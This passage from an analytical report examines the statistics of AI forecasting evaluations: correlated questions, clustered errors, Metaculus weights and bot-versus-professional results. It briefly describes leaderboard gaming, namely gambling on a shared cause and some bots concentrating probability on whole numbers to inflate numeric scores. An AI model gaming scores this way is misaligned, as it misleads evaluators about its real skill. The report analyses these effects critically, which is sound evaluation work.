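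Questions built from one template can be correlated even when they concern different places. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that ForecastBench's dataset questions used few templates. Of 6,402 questions in an early version of the whole question bank, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. These asked whether a country would have more events of some type than its average over the previous year, or more than ten times as many. Another 509 asked whether a share price or similar market price would rise, and 52 asked whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on one date than on another. A single heatwave can determine the answers to most of the French questions. Correlation among the conflict questions is more likely to come from the forecasters. If one bot tends to forecast a fall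 in events after a bad year and another doesn't, their forecasts will differ in the same direction for many countries.

Some events affect an entire period. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which they expect would have affected nearly every question of real-world relevance. A shock like this makes the whole question set one cluster, so even a tiny correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. With an average ρ of 0.01 over all pairs, 1,000 questions are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and adding more questions from the same period can never raise that number above 100.

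Whether the average is as high as 0.01 depends on the two forecasters. If their disagreements vary in direction, a common shock helps each forecaster on some questions and hurts it on others. A high average is most likely when one forecaster consistently gives higher probabilities of change, because an eventful quarter will then favour it on almost every question and a quiet quarter will favour the other.

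### Clustered standard errors

If the organisers know which questions belong together, they can let the data show how much the correlation matters. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, and gives a version for paired comparisons:

1. Subtract the overall average from each score difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total, and add up the squares.
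4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

The ordinary standard error squares each question's deviation before adding, so it is the same whether or not the deviations share a sign. The clustered standard error adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If a bot does 0.1 better than its average on all 15 mpox questions, these add 15 × 0.1² = 0.15 to the ordinary sum of squares and (15 × 0.1)² = 2.25 to the clustered one. Deviations that cancel out within a cluster add almost nothing to the clustered sum. If the questions within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster acts as one observation.

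Miller tried the method on three language-model tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for clustering tripled its standard error, so its results were only about as precise as those from 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth. These figures are for one model's scores and could be lower or higher for the difference between two models.

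The method needs many clusters because each one supplies only a single total for estimating the spread. With just one cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero when the uncertainty is greatest. With five clusters of equal size, a test with the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors finds a difference between equally good forecasters about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With ten, it does so about 10% of the time. A *t*-test on the cluster averages corrects this error rate, but with five clusters it requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors, so its power is low.

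Very unequal cluster sizes can make significance tests unreliable even when there are dozens of clusters. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports simulations with 50 clusters whose sizes followed the number of companies incorporated in each US state. One of the bootstrap methods found far too many false effects when the largest cluster was among those treated. Methods based on the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, were much more reliable. These were regressions on economic data, but a question bank that draws half its questions from one conflict database has similarly unequal clusters.

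A bootstrap still requires identifying clusters, because it has to redraw them whole. Redrawing single questions treats related questions as independent. The bootstrap procedure in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, redraws individual scores, which is sound only if each score already covers everything that depends on one event. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue more generally against standard errors that assume a large number of independent questions. They found that bootstrap intervals also performed poorly and that Bayesian intervals were much more reliable.

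Allowing for dependence can sometimes narrow a confidence interval. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested a method that ranks investment factors each month by their expected returns, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. Treating the 36 months as independent gave a 95% interval of −0.023 to 0.282 for the average correlation. Resampling blocks of six consecutive months gave a narrower interval, 0.039 to 0.228, which excludes zero. Good months tended slightly to follow bad ones, which may explain some of the narrowing. But 36 months contain only six separate blocks, too few for much confidence in the narrower interval, and the paper treats the result with caution.

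Someone also has to decide which questions belong to the same cluster. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes automatically grouping questions whose texts have similar meanings and using the number of groups as the effective number of questions. This assumes ρ = 1 inside each group, which would reduce the 15 mpox questions to one. The method would also probably miss the link between questions that share a cause but little vocabulary, such as one about mpox in Germany and one about an airline's share price.

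Such links between clusters are the hardest to deal with, because Miller's formula assumes that clusters are independent. Suppose that 1,000 questions fall into 200 clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.2 inside clusters and 0.01 between them. Allowing only for the correlation inside clusters gives an effective number of 556 questions. The true number is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2 + 995 × 0.01), or about 85, so the reported standard error would be roughly two and a half times too small. We can't detect this from the scores of one period, because a shock that shifts every score difference by the same amount also shifts the average, and subtracting the average removes it.

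### Metaculus' question weights

Metaculus chose to assume the correlation instead of estimating it. For the 2024 tournament it proposed giving an independent question a weight of 1 and related questions less. In a group of *N* logically related questions, such as several thresholds for one quantity, each has a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1).

Metaculus gave a repeated question a weight of ½ the second time it was asked, ⅓ the third time and so on, partly because bots might by then be able to copy earlier forecasts. For questions that were only similar, such as those on the favourability ratings of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, it used its own judgement to set the weights.

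In the weighted *t*-test, the bot's average head-to-head score is a weighted average, and its standard error is the weighted standard deviation divided by the square root of the total weight. The degrees of freedom are the total weight minus one, instead of the number of questions minus one, which makes the test slightly stricter. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A hundred questions therefore counted as roughly 70, and the standard error was about 20% larger than without weights.

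This procedure is sound if the total weight of each group equals its effective number of questions. The standard error is then correct for score differences of equal variance, and no other set of weights would give a more precise average. Unlike clustered standard errors, it also works with few groups. Everything depends on whether the formula assumes the right correlation, which follows from setting the group's total weight equal to *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]:

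| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ | Effective number for evenly spaced thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The implied correlation falls steeply as the group grows. That would make sense for a list of countries, because a list of 15 is likely to span more regions than a list of two. It makes less sense for thresholds, where the correlation in the simple case above is 0.5 regardless of their number. The implied correlation is exactly right for three such thresholds, too high for two and too low for six, the largest group in the 2024 tournament.

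The weight for pairs is hard to defend for any kind of question. Each further question in a group should add less to the total weight than the one before, but a second question adds only 0.06 and a third adds 0.44. This happens because the formula would give a single question a weight of 0.5, but Metaculus gives it 1.

Group size is also a poor guide to correlation in some large groups. Metaculus gives the example of 64 questions on which team will win the March Madness basketball tournament, and considers a total weight of about six a big improvement on 64. But if the teams had equal chances, the 64 questions would provide at least as much evidence in a paired comparison as 63 independent questions of the same kind. Exactly one of the 64 would resolve Yes, and 64 unrelated questions with the same odds would produce about one Yes on average, so luck affects the total by nearly the same amount.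 Each question provides little evidence almost entirely because it is a long shot, rather than because it is correlated with the others.

Weighting changed some bots' ranks considerably in the standings of September 22, 2024. The Metaculus bot mf-bot-1, which ran on GPT-4o, rose from 13th to 6th. It had scored below −25 on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as one and a half questions after weighting. RyansAGI, a bot by Metaculus employee Ryan Beck, fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. The average score of mf-bot-3 improved from −5 to −2.

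Metaculus reasonably took these moves as a sign of how much noise remained after 100 questions, but the moves don't show that the weighted order was closer to the truth. A better test would check whether weighted scores from one half of the questions predict scores on the other half more accurately than unweighted scores do.

The same data show that a few questions can support only weak conclusions. For a bot called SynapseSeer, with a total weight of only five, the weighted *t*-test gave an interval from −115 to 130, while the weighted bootstrap gave −4 to 10. Metaculus sensibly kept the *t*-test as its standard method and acknowledged that its weights do not capture the full covariance between questions.

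The correction was smaller in the next tournament. According to Metaculus, the questions that the leading bot answered had a total weight of 237.6, out of 280 questions asked only of bots. By the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus staff were also choosing the Pros' questions by hand from each week's bot questions to cover varied themes and avoid correlated resolutions, according to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. This makes each Pro forecast more informative, but it relies on staff to notice common causes in advance.

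### Gambling on a shared cause

When questions share a cause, gambling on that cause can also give a forecaster a better chance of topping the leaderboard than reporting honest probabilities, even though honest probabilities give the best expected Brier and log scores. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who faces many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster works out each probability under a Republican and a Democratic president and averages the two. A gambler picks one party and answers every question as if it had already won the election. If the guess is right, the gambler beats the honest forecaster on many questions. If it is wrong, the gambler ends up near the bottom, but somebody who guessed the other way comes first.

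Their toy model makes this exact. A hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of visible coin flips will favour heads or tails. If the hidden coin lands heads, each visible flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and otherwise a one-third chance. Three forecasters must give a probability of heads for every flip before seeing any of them. Their expected log scores per flip, where higher is better, are:

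| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both cases. With enough flips, one of the two gamblers is almost certain to win.

More flips don't help because the correlation between any two flips is 1/9. In a comparison between a gambler and the honest forecaster, the effective number of questions is therefore at most nine, however long the series. An ordinary paired test on 1,000 flips ignores this correlation and would typically put the lucky gambler more than five standard errors ahead of the honest forecaster, although the gambler's strategy is worse on average. Clustered standard errors can't correct this, since all the flips belong to one cluster.

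Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one, and considering how many competitors were likely to give similar predictions. They also cite earlier work by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, which found that the incentive to answer this way exists even when the outcomes are unrelated.

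It is less clear whether AI systems do this. The strategy requires making the same assumption on every question, and Paleka and colleagues note that current models are not very consistent from one question to the next, though a developer could write the assumption into the prompt. The leaderboard can be misleading even if nobody gambles on purpose. If many models enter, each with its own slant on politics or the economy, the one whose slant happened to suit the period will tend to come first, and its score will overstate its skill. The toy model probably exaggerates the gambler's advantage in a tournament that runs for months, because an honest bot can update its forecasts as soon as the election is over, so the gambler gains only on questions answered before then. Paleka and colleagues propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single election doesn't decide the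 results in all of them.

### How many elections it takes

US presidential elections are an extreme case of clustering, with about 50 state results that all depend on one national campaign. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, write the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over *N* states and *T* elections as

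σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (*NT*) + σ²ρ ÷ *T*.

Adding states reduces only the first term, while reducing the second requires more elections, which happen every four years. This is another form of the design effect. At ρ = 0.2, 51 results from a single election carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones.

Grimmer and colleagues estimated how long it would take to compare real forecasts by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 election model as the truth and simulating series of up to 1,000 elections from it, including the correlations between states. They then compared a forecaster who knew that model perfectly with four others: The Cycle, *The Economist*, the prediction market PredictIt and FiveThirtyEight's own outdated forecast from 2016. It took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to distinguish the perfect forecaster from the others by Brier score on the state results, even though 14 elections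 include more than 700 state results. It took between 39 and more than 1,000 elections when the measure was the average error in predicted electoral votes.

These waits are long even though the standard behind them is fairly lenient. Grimmer and colleagues count two forecasters as distinguishable once either 95% of the simulated score differences fall on one side of zero or the band containing 95% of them excludes zero. They use the band to compare real forecasts, which corresponds to a two-sided test with only about 50% power. Reaching 80% power would take about twice as many elections. They also assume that the polls, the parties and the forecasters' methods never change.

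In his reply, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on *The Economist*'s forecast, objected to another of their calculations. It found that a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to be reliably ahead of a pundit who flips a coin. The calculation uses only who won, but forecasters also predict the margin. Correctly predicting a landslide, as good models did in 1984, is much stronger evidence of skill than correctly picking the winner. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that a coin-flipper would not even know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic.

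Gelman's point about margins also applies to benchmarks, since a forecast of a number can provide more evidence than a forecast of whether it will pass a threshold. But a national polling error shifts the margin in every state at once, so using margins doesn't remove the correlation between states. Gelman agreed with Grimmer and colleagues that there are far too few elections to rank serious forecasts, such as those of *The Economist* and FiveThirtyEight.

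## What tournaments between bots and professional forecasters have shown

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters five times, on about 100 shared questions each time. The professionals had the better average in all five comparisons. Their lead was statistically significant in three, but by the spring of 2026 it had shrunk to almost nothing. About 100 questions are enough to detect a large gap, but they are weak evidence about how the gap changed from one quarter to the next.

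### One test per tournament

In September 2024, about two weeks before the first tournament ended, mf-bot-3 ranked 40th when Metaculus compared the bots with one another, but first when it compared them with the Pros' median forecast. The rankings differed partly because mf-bot-3 scored −383 on the "Rockstar" question, which counted only in the ranking among bots because the Pros had not answered it. Metaculus attributed such differences mainly to noise. With related questions given less weight, the comparison with the Pros had a total weight of only 47 questions, and the 95% interval for mf-bot-3's average lead ran from −14 to 28 points.

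Metaculus reported that, once all the questions had resolved, the Pros' median forecast beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the Pros' questions. The bot running this version of Claude finished 13th of 55 bots that quarter and 42nd of 44 the next.

To avoid testing dozens of bots one by one, Metaculus decided in advance to make one main comparison, between a team of bots and ten paid professional forecasters (Pros). The Pros answer about 100 of the bots' 300 to 400 questions, and the bots' results on the remaining questions determine which of them join the team. A bot that was merely lucky on those remaining questions should lose its advantage on the Pros' questions. This protection is incomplete if questions in the two sets depend on the same events, because a lucky guess about an election, for example, could help a bot in both.

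In 2024, Metaculus first picked the ten bots that were most clearly better than their rivals. It then tried teams of different sizes on the qualifying questions and kept the size whose median forecast scored best. In the fourth quarter, the chosen team was a single bot, pgodzinai, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin. It scored 29.0 on a rescaled log score, compared with 28.4 for the top two bots together and 26.3 for all ten. Differences this small could easily be luck. Since 2025, Metaculus has taken the ten bots with the highest total scores, a rule it adopted before it knew the results.

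### The five results

| Tournament | Shared questions | Bots in the team | Bot team's head-to-head score (95% interval) | Two-sided p-value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 (weighted) | 9 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) | 0.036 | 5.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 96 (weighted) | 1 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) | 0.079 | 5.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | 10 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) | 0.001 | 5.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | 10 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) | 0.00001 | 4.3 |
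| Spring 2026 | 99 | 10 | −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4) | 0.49 | 1.8 |

A negative score means the Pros did better. The standard errors were calculated from the widths of the intervals. Metaculus published one-sided p-values for the last two tournaments, 0.00001 and 0.247, which are converted in the table so that all five are comparable.

In the first four tournaments the standard error was about 5 points, so the smallest detectable difference was about 2.8 × 5 = 14 points. This is a very large gap. If every event had a 50% chance, a forecaster who said 25% or 75% at random would score about 14 points worse on average than one who always said 50%.

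The Pros' lead was about that large. If the true lead was 15 points in all four tournaments, each test had roughly an 85% chance of a significant result, and there was about an even chance that at least one of the four would not be significant. The p-value of 0.079 in the fourth quarter of 2024 is therefore not evidence that the bots had nearly caught up.

### How much one question can matter

One question in the fourth quarter of 2024 was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. According to Metaculus, the Pros knew that Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. The bot pgodzinai put the value at $1.2 trillion in its comments and gave Nvidia a 3% chance. Nvidia didn't finish the year first, so the bot gained 124 points on the Pros because of a factual error. At full weight, that raised the bot's average for the whole comparison by 1.3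 points.

Metaculus also looked at the five questions on which pgodzinai did worst against the Pros. The bot had given these events probabilities between 12% and 23%, the Pros had given them between 60% and 86%, and all five happened. Metaculus calculated that the chance of this was less than one in 1,000 if the bot's probabilities were right. But on the bot's five best questions, the Pros gave probabilities between 62% and 91%, and none of the events happened. The chance of that was about one in 2,000 if the Pros' probabilities were right. Neither number is good evidence, because selecting the most extreme scores after the results are known will turn up questions that make one side look badly wrong.

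Smaller studies are even more exposed to this kind of luck. In 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* compared an ensemble of 12 language models with a human crowd on 31 questions and found no significant difference. If each question were as noisy as in the first four Metaculus comparisons, 31 questions would give 80% power only for a gap of about 25 points, which is larger than the Pros' lead in any tournament. A true gap of 15 points would be missed more than 60% of the time, so finding no significant difference in such a study is compatible with a large human advantage.

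A live test in August 2025 compared AIA Forecaster, another AI system, with market prices on 64 questions. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of 11 of its analyses, notes that the system's developers considered 64 questions too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

### Whether the gap changed between quarters

Between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, the bots' score improved from −11.3 to −8.9. The change was a third of a standard error, and Metaculus said it was not significant. The scores for the next two quarters seemed to show the Pros widening their lead.

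The largest change among the first four tournaments was the fall of 11.1 points from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Both results have errors, so the standard error of the change is √(5.0² + 4.3²) = 6.6, and the fall is only 1.7 standard errors. Even this overstates the evidence, because it compares the two most different results out of four. If the true gap had never changed, the highest and lowest of four results with standard errors of 5 points would still differ by about 10 points on average.

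Metaculus saw no trend and concluded that the true score might have been −15 throughout. Its four results fit that well, since their average, weighted by precision, is −14.9 and they vary around it no more than chance would explain. A change in the score between two such quarters would have to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Metaculus' synthesis estimates that language models gain about 0.9 points a month on its own leaderboard. If the same pace applied here, a 20-point gain would take almost two years.

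Metaculus also changed the types of questions it asked, which were all yes/no until 2025. In the first quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus, the bots scored −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice questions, which account for more than half of the Pros' total lead. On yes/no questions, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8 in the first four tournaments. Most of the apparent drop at the start of 2025 disappears when only yes/no questions are counted, although the two 2025 scores come from only about 50 questions each and have standard errors of roughly 6 to 8 points.

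Both sides were also changing, so the gap between them could have stayed constant even if both improved. Metaculus kept running a simple GPT-4o bot, with only small changes to its prompt and news source. The bot's rank fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and finally 82nd of 96. This suggests that the other bots were improving, though ranks also depend on who joins late or drops out. The Pros were learning to work as a team. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, and the Pros Metaculus asked said that this helped more than AI tools did.

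### The spring 2026 result

The latest comparison has no more questions than the earlier ones, but it is much more precise, with a standard error of 1.8 points. This is because the spread of the score differences fell to 18 points per question, from between 42 and 57 in the earlier ones. The spread depends mainly on how far apart the two forecasts are. For yes/no questions near even odds, a spread of 18 points corresponds to a typical disagreement like 50% against 59%, while the earlier spreads correspond to disagreements like 50% against 70% or 76%.

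The bot team's forecasts had evidently moved much closer to the Pros'. The most obvious explanation is that the bots improved, but the Pros can also use AI tools in their research. If they use the same models as the bots, the two groups' forecasts will become more alike, and the human benchmark will partly measure what people can do with AI.

There is good evidence that the gap narrowed, but it comes from pooling the earlier tournaments rather than from a steady trend across them. The bots' score rose by 18.8 points from the second quarter of 2025, with a standard error of 4.7. That quarter was the bots' worst, so the comparison overstates the improvement. The rise from the average of the first four tournaments is still 13.7 points, more than four standard errors, but the rise from the fourth quarter of 2024 alone is only 1.4 standard errors.

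A change in question types doesn't explain the bots' improvement. There were only 9 multiple-choice questions in the spring, but if the three types had appeared in the same proportions as in the second quarter of 2025, the bots' score would have been about −1.6 instead of −1.3. The bots improved on all three types but beat the Pros only on numeric questions, where their score rose from −23.2 to +3.5. On the other 72 questions, they still trailed by about 2.8.

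The numeric scores need some caution. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without better forecasting, and people could hardly do the same by hand. Metaculus converted the affected questions when it discovered this. Its software also rejects the very worst numeric forecasts from bots, so those forecasts don't lower the bots' scores.

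The interval for the spring result runs from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of 2.4, so the result is too imprecise to call a tie. It does make a Pro lead anywhere near 15 points unlikely. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, confirming it with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 tournaments of this size.

The Pros' win rate in the spring seems to favour them more clearly. They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if each side had an even chance on every question. But a forecaster can win most questions and still be less accurate. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 20% will beat one who says 30% seven times out of ten, but will have the worse average score. Many of the bots' wins in the spring were large.

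Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots as individuals, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. These nine results are not independent, because the Pros answered the same 99 questions after seeing one another's forecasts. The ranking also used total scores, which penalise missed questions. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered 71 of the 99 questions, came 15th but would have come fifth on average score per question.

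### Rankings among the bots

Comparisons between bots can use all the tournament's questions, but even the 297 in spring 2026 were too few to separate the leaders. The top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus left out the Pros' questions when it chose the bot team that faced the Pros, and this replaced two of the top ten, cassi and jonahSingerbot, with laertes and nostreambot.

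A result that recurs across several models is weaker evidence when the models answer the same questions. Metaculus ran eight language models in a standard version and in a version that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. If the pairs were independent and reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.4%. But all eight pairs answered the same questions, so their results may be correlated. For example, if more reasoning makes every model more cautious, a quarter in which cautious forecasts score better will favour longer reasoning in all eight pairs. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had done worse with more reasoning than without it.

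### The FutureEval leaderboard

FutureEval also has a leaderboard for language models, separate from the bot tournaments. Metaculus gives each model the same prompt on most of its open questions and scores the forecasts as the questions resolve (*FutureEval*, 2026). The leaderboard therefore has no fixed number of questions, and a new model starts with no scored forecasts.

Metaculus' May 2026 synthesis put the best model about 16 points behind the Pros, with no uncertainty interval for that gap, and extrapolated the trend linearly to predict that models would overtake the Pros around June 2027. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass the Metaculus community's combined forecast by April, but the May synthesis described models as still nearing that level.

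The 16-point gap is consistent with the much smaller gap in the spring tournament. The leaderboard tests single models with a simple prompt, while the tournament team combined ten of the best bots, many of which do extensive research before they forecast. In the autumn of 2025, the five best bots of this kind beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates this advantage with about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

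Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* added those nine months to the leaderboard's trend and estimated that the best AI forecasters were about 5 points behind the Pros in July 2026, with parity about six months away. The estimate depends on the trend staying linear and on an advantage measured in a single season. The spring tournament is a more direct test, and its result was already compatible with parity.

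### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions. An AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Rankings in the Cup are unstable. In the spring, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Only two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were also in the top ten of an interim summer table, and the bot Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. Placings can also look better than they are because many entrants answer few questions. A simple Metaculus bot came 33rd in the spring Cup, which had 1,130 human entrants. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

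One AI win in the summer Cup is about what we would expect if the best AIs and the best humans were equally good. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reported that AIs held five of the top ten places at one point in the summer. If the real contenders were five AIs and five humans of equal skill, an AI would win half the time, and AIs would take at least three of the first five places half the time. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the Cup, so the win is some evidence against the view that AIs were still clearly behind, but hardly any evidence that they are ahead.

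*Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, citing the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans. The Cup results are consistent with AIs equaling top humans but don't establish that AIs beat them. If five AIs and five humans competed with equal skill, the chance of AIs winning every Cup would fall to 3% only after five Cups.

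## What the ForecastBench leaderboard can and cannot separate

ForecastBench collects far more forecasts than the Metaculus tournaments. By August 2026, its entrants had made more than 400,000 forecasts on market questions that have resolved. But according to Dominus, these forecasts cover only about 3,000 questions, and the superforecasters' market score is based on 57 questions. The leaderboard can separate strong AI systems from weak ones, but it can't yet show whether the best AI systems are better or worse than superforecasters.

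### Forecasts and outcomes

In the original design, a round had 1,000 questions, and Karger and colleagues calculated that each model gave about 11,250 forecasts on them. Half of the questions were pairs, each made from two other questions in the round. For each pair, the model gave four probabilities: that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Type of question | Questions | Forecasts per question | Forecasts | New outcomes |
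|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Pair of market questions | 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Dataset | 250 | 8 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Pair of dataset questions | 250 | 32 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 11,250 | 2,250 |

The result of a pair follows from the results of its two single questions, so the pairs supplied 80% of the forecasts without adding any events. They do test whether a model's forecasts account for the relationship between two events, such as a stock market record and a recession. But a surprise that makes the forecast on a single question inaccurate also tends to make the forecasts on every pair containing that question inaccurate.

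The first ranking of language models covered four horizons and listed 6,389 scores. If question pairs and single questions resolved at the same rate, those scores were based on only about 1,280 outcomes. The current rounds of 500 questions omit the pairs, so a model now gives at most 2,250 forecasts per round.

Dataset questions still repeat the same data series at several horizons. For a share price that moves at random, the outcomes at 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days have an average correlation of 0.29. If one forecaster's probabilities are higher than another's by the same amount at all five horizons, the five outcomes provide about as much information for comparing them as 2.3 independent questions.

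This overlap matters most for the superforecasters, who took part only once. Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset questions for them, but they received only 200 questions, 90 of them market questions. The 521 must therefore be outcomes of about 110 dataset questions at up to five horizons. If all the underlying series behaved like share prices, these outcomes would be equivalent to about 240 independent questions, or fewer if the series are related to one another.

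The conflict database ACLED is a smaller problem than its share of the early question bank suggests. It supplied half of the bank, but Karger and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from each of nine sources, so only about one question in nine came from ACLED. The same rule gave too much weight to a small source, the French temperature questions. The bank held 52 of these, and an equal share of the 500 single questions would be about 55. Nearly all of the 52 must therefore have entered the first round, where they made up about a fifth of the dataset questions. Each would resolve Yes if a later day was warmer than the day forecasts were due, so unusually warm weather on that due date in July 2024 would have made No more likely for all of them.

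### The independence assumption

In an appendix, Karger and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their significance tests: "We assume that each question is independent of the other questions." They hope to study correlation in future work but think it is unlikely to change their results meaningfully, because the questions come from diverse subjects and sources.

A diverse question set reduces correlation between sources. For example, a French heatwave has no obvious connection with the number of riots in the Philippines. But diversity doesn't reduce correlation within a source or between horizons of the same question.

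Whether this changes the results depends on the size of the gap. In the 2024 results, the superforecasters beat the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.026 with a p-value below 0.001. The reassurance is reasonable here because a gap with that p-value is at least 3.3 standard errors wide and would remain significant at the 5% level even if the effective number of questions were little more than a third of the nominal number.

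The evidence for the ranking of the models is much weaker. GPT-4o trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.005, and Karger and colleagues give the p-value as below 0.01. If it was only just below, the difference would stop being significant at the 5% level once the effective sample size fell to 58% of the nominal one. The pairs alone could easily reduce it that much if the test counted each forecast separately.

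### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The best AI systems of 2026 have never answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so their ranking relative to the superforecasters depends on the difficulty adjustment, which works differently for the two types of question.

For a market question, the institute calculates an adjusted score by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due (the due-date price) from the forecaster's Brier score. If the price was 70% and the forecaster said 80%, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the event happens and 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market. Two forecasters can therefore be compared by how each did against the market.

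This comparison is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it isn't. Entrants do best against the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. The difference averages 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. But it is only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries, and correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters answered changes their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The comparison also assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026, which this correction doesn't test.

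Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It models each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. It can then use the forecaster effects to compare people and systems that never answered the same questions. For example, if the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same older model by 0.04 on later questions, the new system is estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters.

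Each step in such a chain adds its own error. If both steps have a standard error of 0.01, the 0.01 lead would have a standard error of 0.014. The older model may also have become worse because its knowledge was out of date, which would make the new system look better than it is. To limit this, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cut-off. As a result, the chain needs at least two models to connect July 2024 with the middle of 2026. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that even the comparison between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5, which was released only seven months after the human round, relied entirely on extrapolation through intermediate models.

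The institute checked the adjustment in a simulation where it knew every forecaster's true skill. According to Dominus, the rank correlation between adjusted scores and true skill was 0.91, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores and 0.81 for a peer score. If skill and scores follow bell curves, these correlations mean that adjusted scores put a randomly chosen pair of forecasters in the right order about 87% of the time, and plain Brier scores about 73%.

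The adjustment is therefore a large improvement when forecasters answer different questions. But a rank correlation covers every pair of forecasters, including many that are far apart in skill. The 13% of pairs in the wrong order will mostly be forecasters of similar skill, such as two systems near the top.

Another weakness of the published Brier Index is that it can change when no forecast has. To convert an adjusted market score to the index, the institute first adds the market's average error over the whole pool of questions. For the superforecasters in August 2026, this gave −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, or 75.6 on the index. In April, when the market's average error was lower, the same forecasts scored 80.3.

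This also affects percentage comparisons. In April, the best AI system scored 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calculated from the index that the system's Brier score was about 50% worse than the superforecasters'. With the August average, the same gap in adjusted scores would have been 33% worse. Reporting the gap in adjusted Brier scores, rather than a percentage, avoids this problem.

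### The 50-day wait

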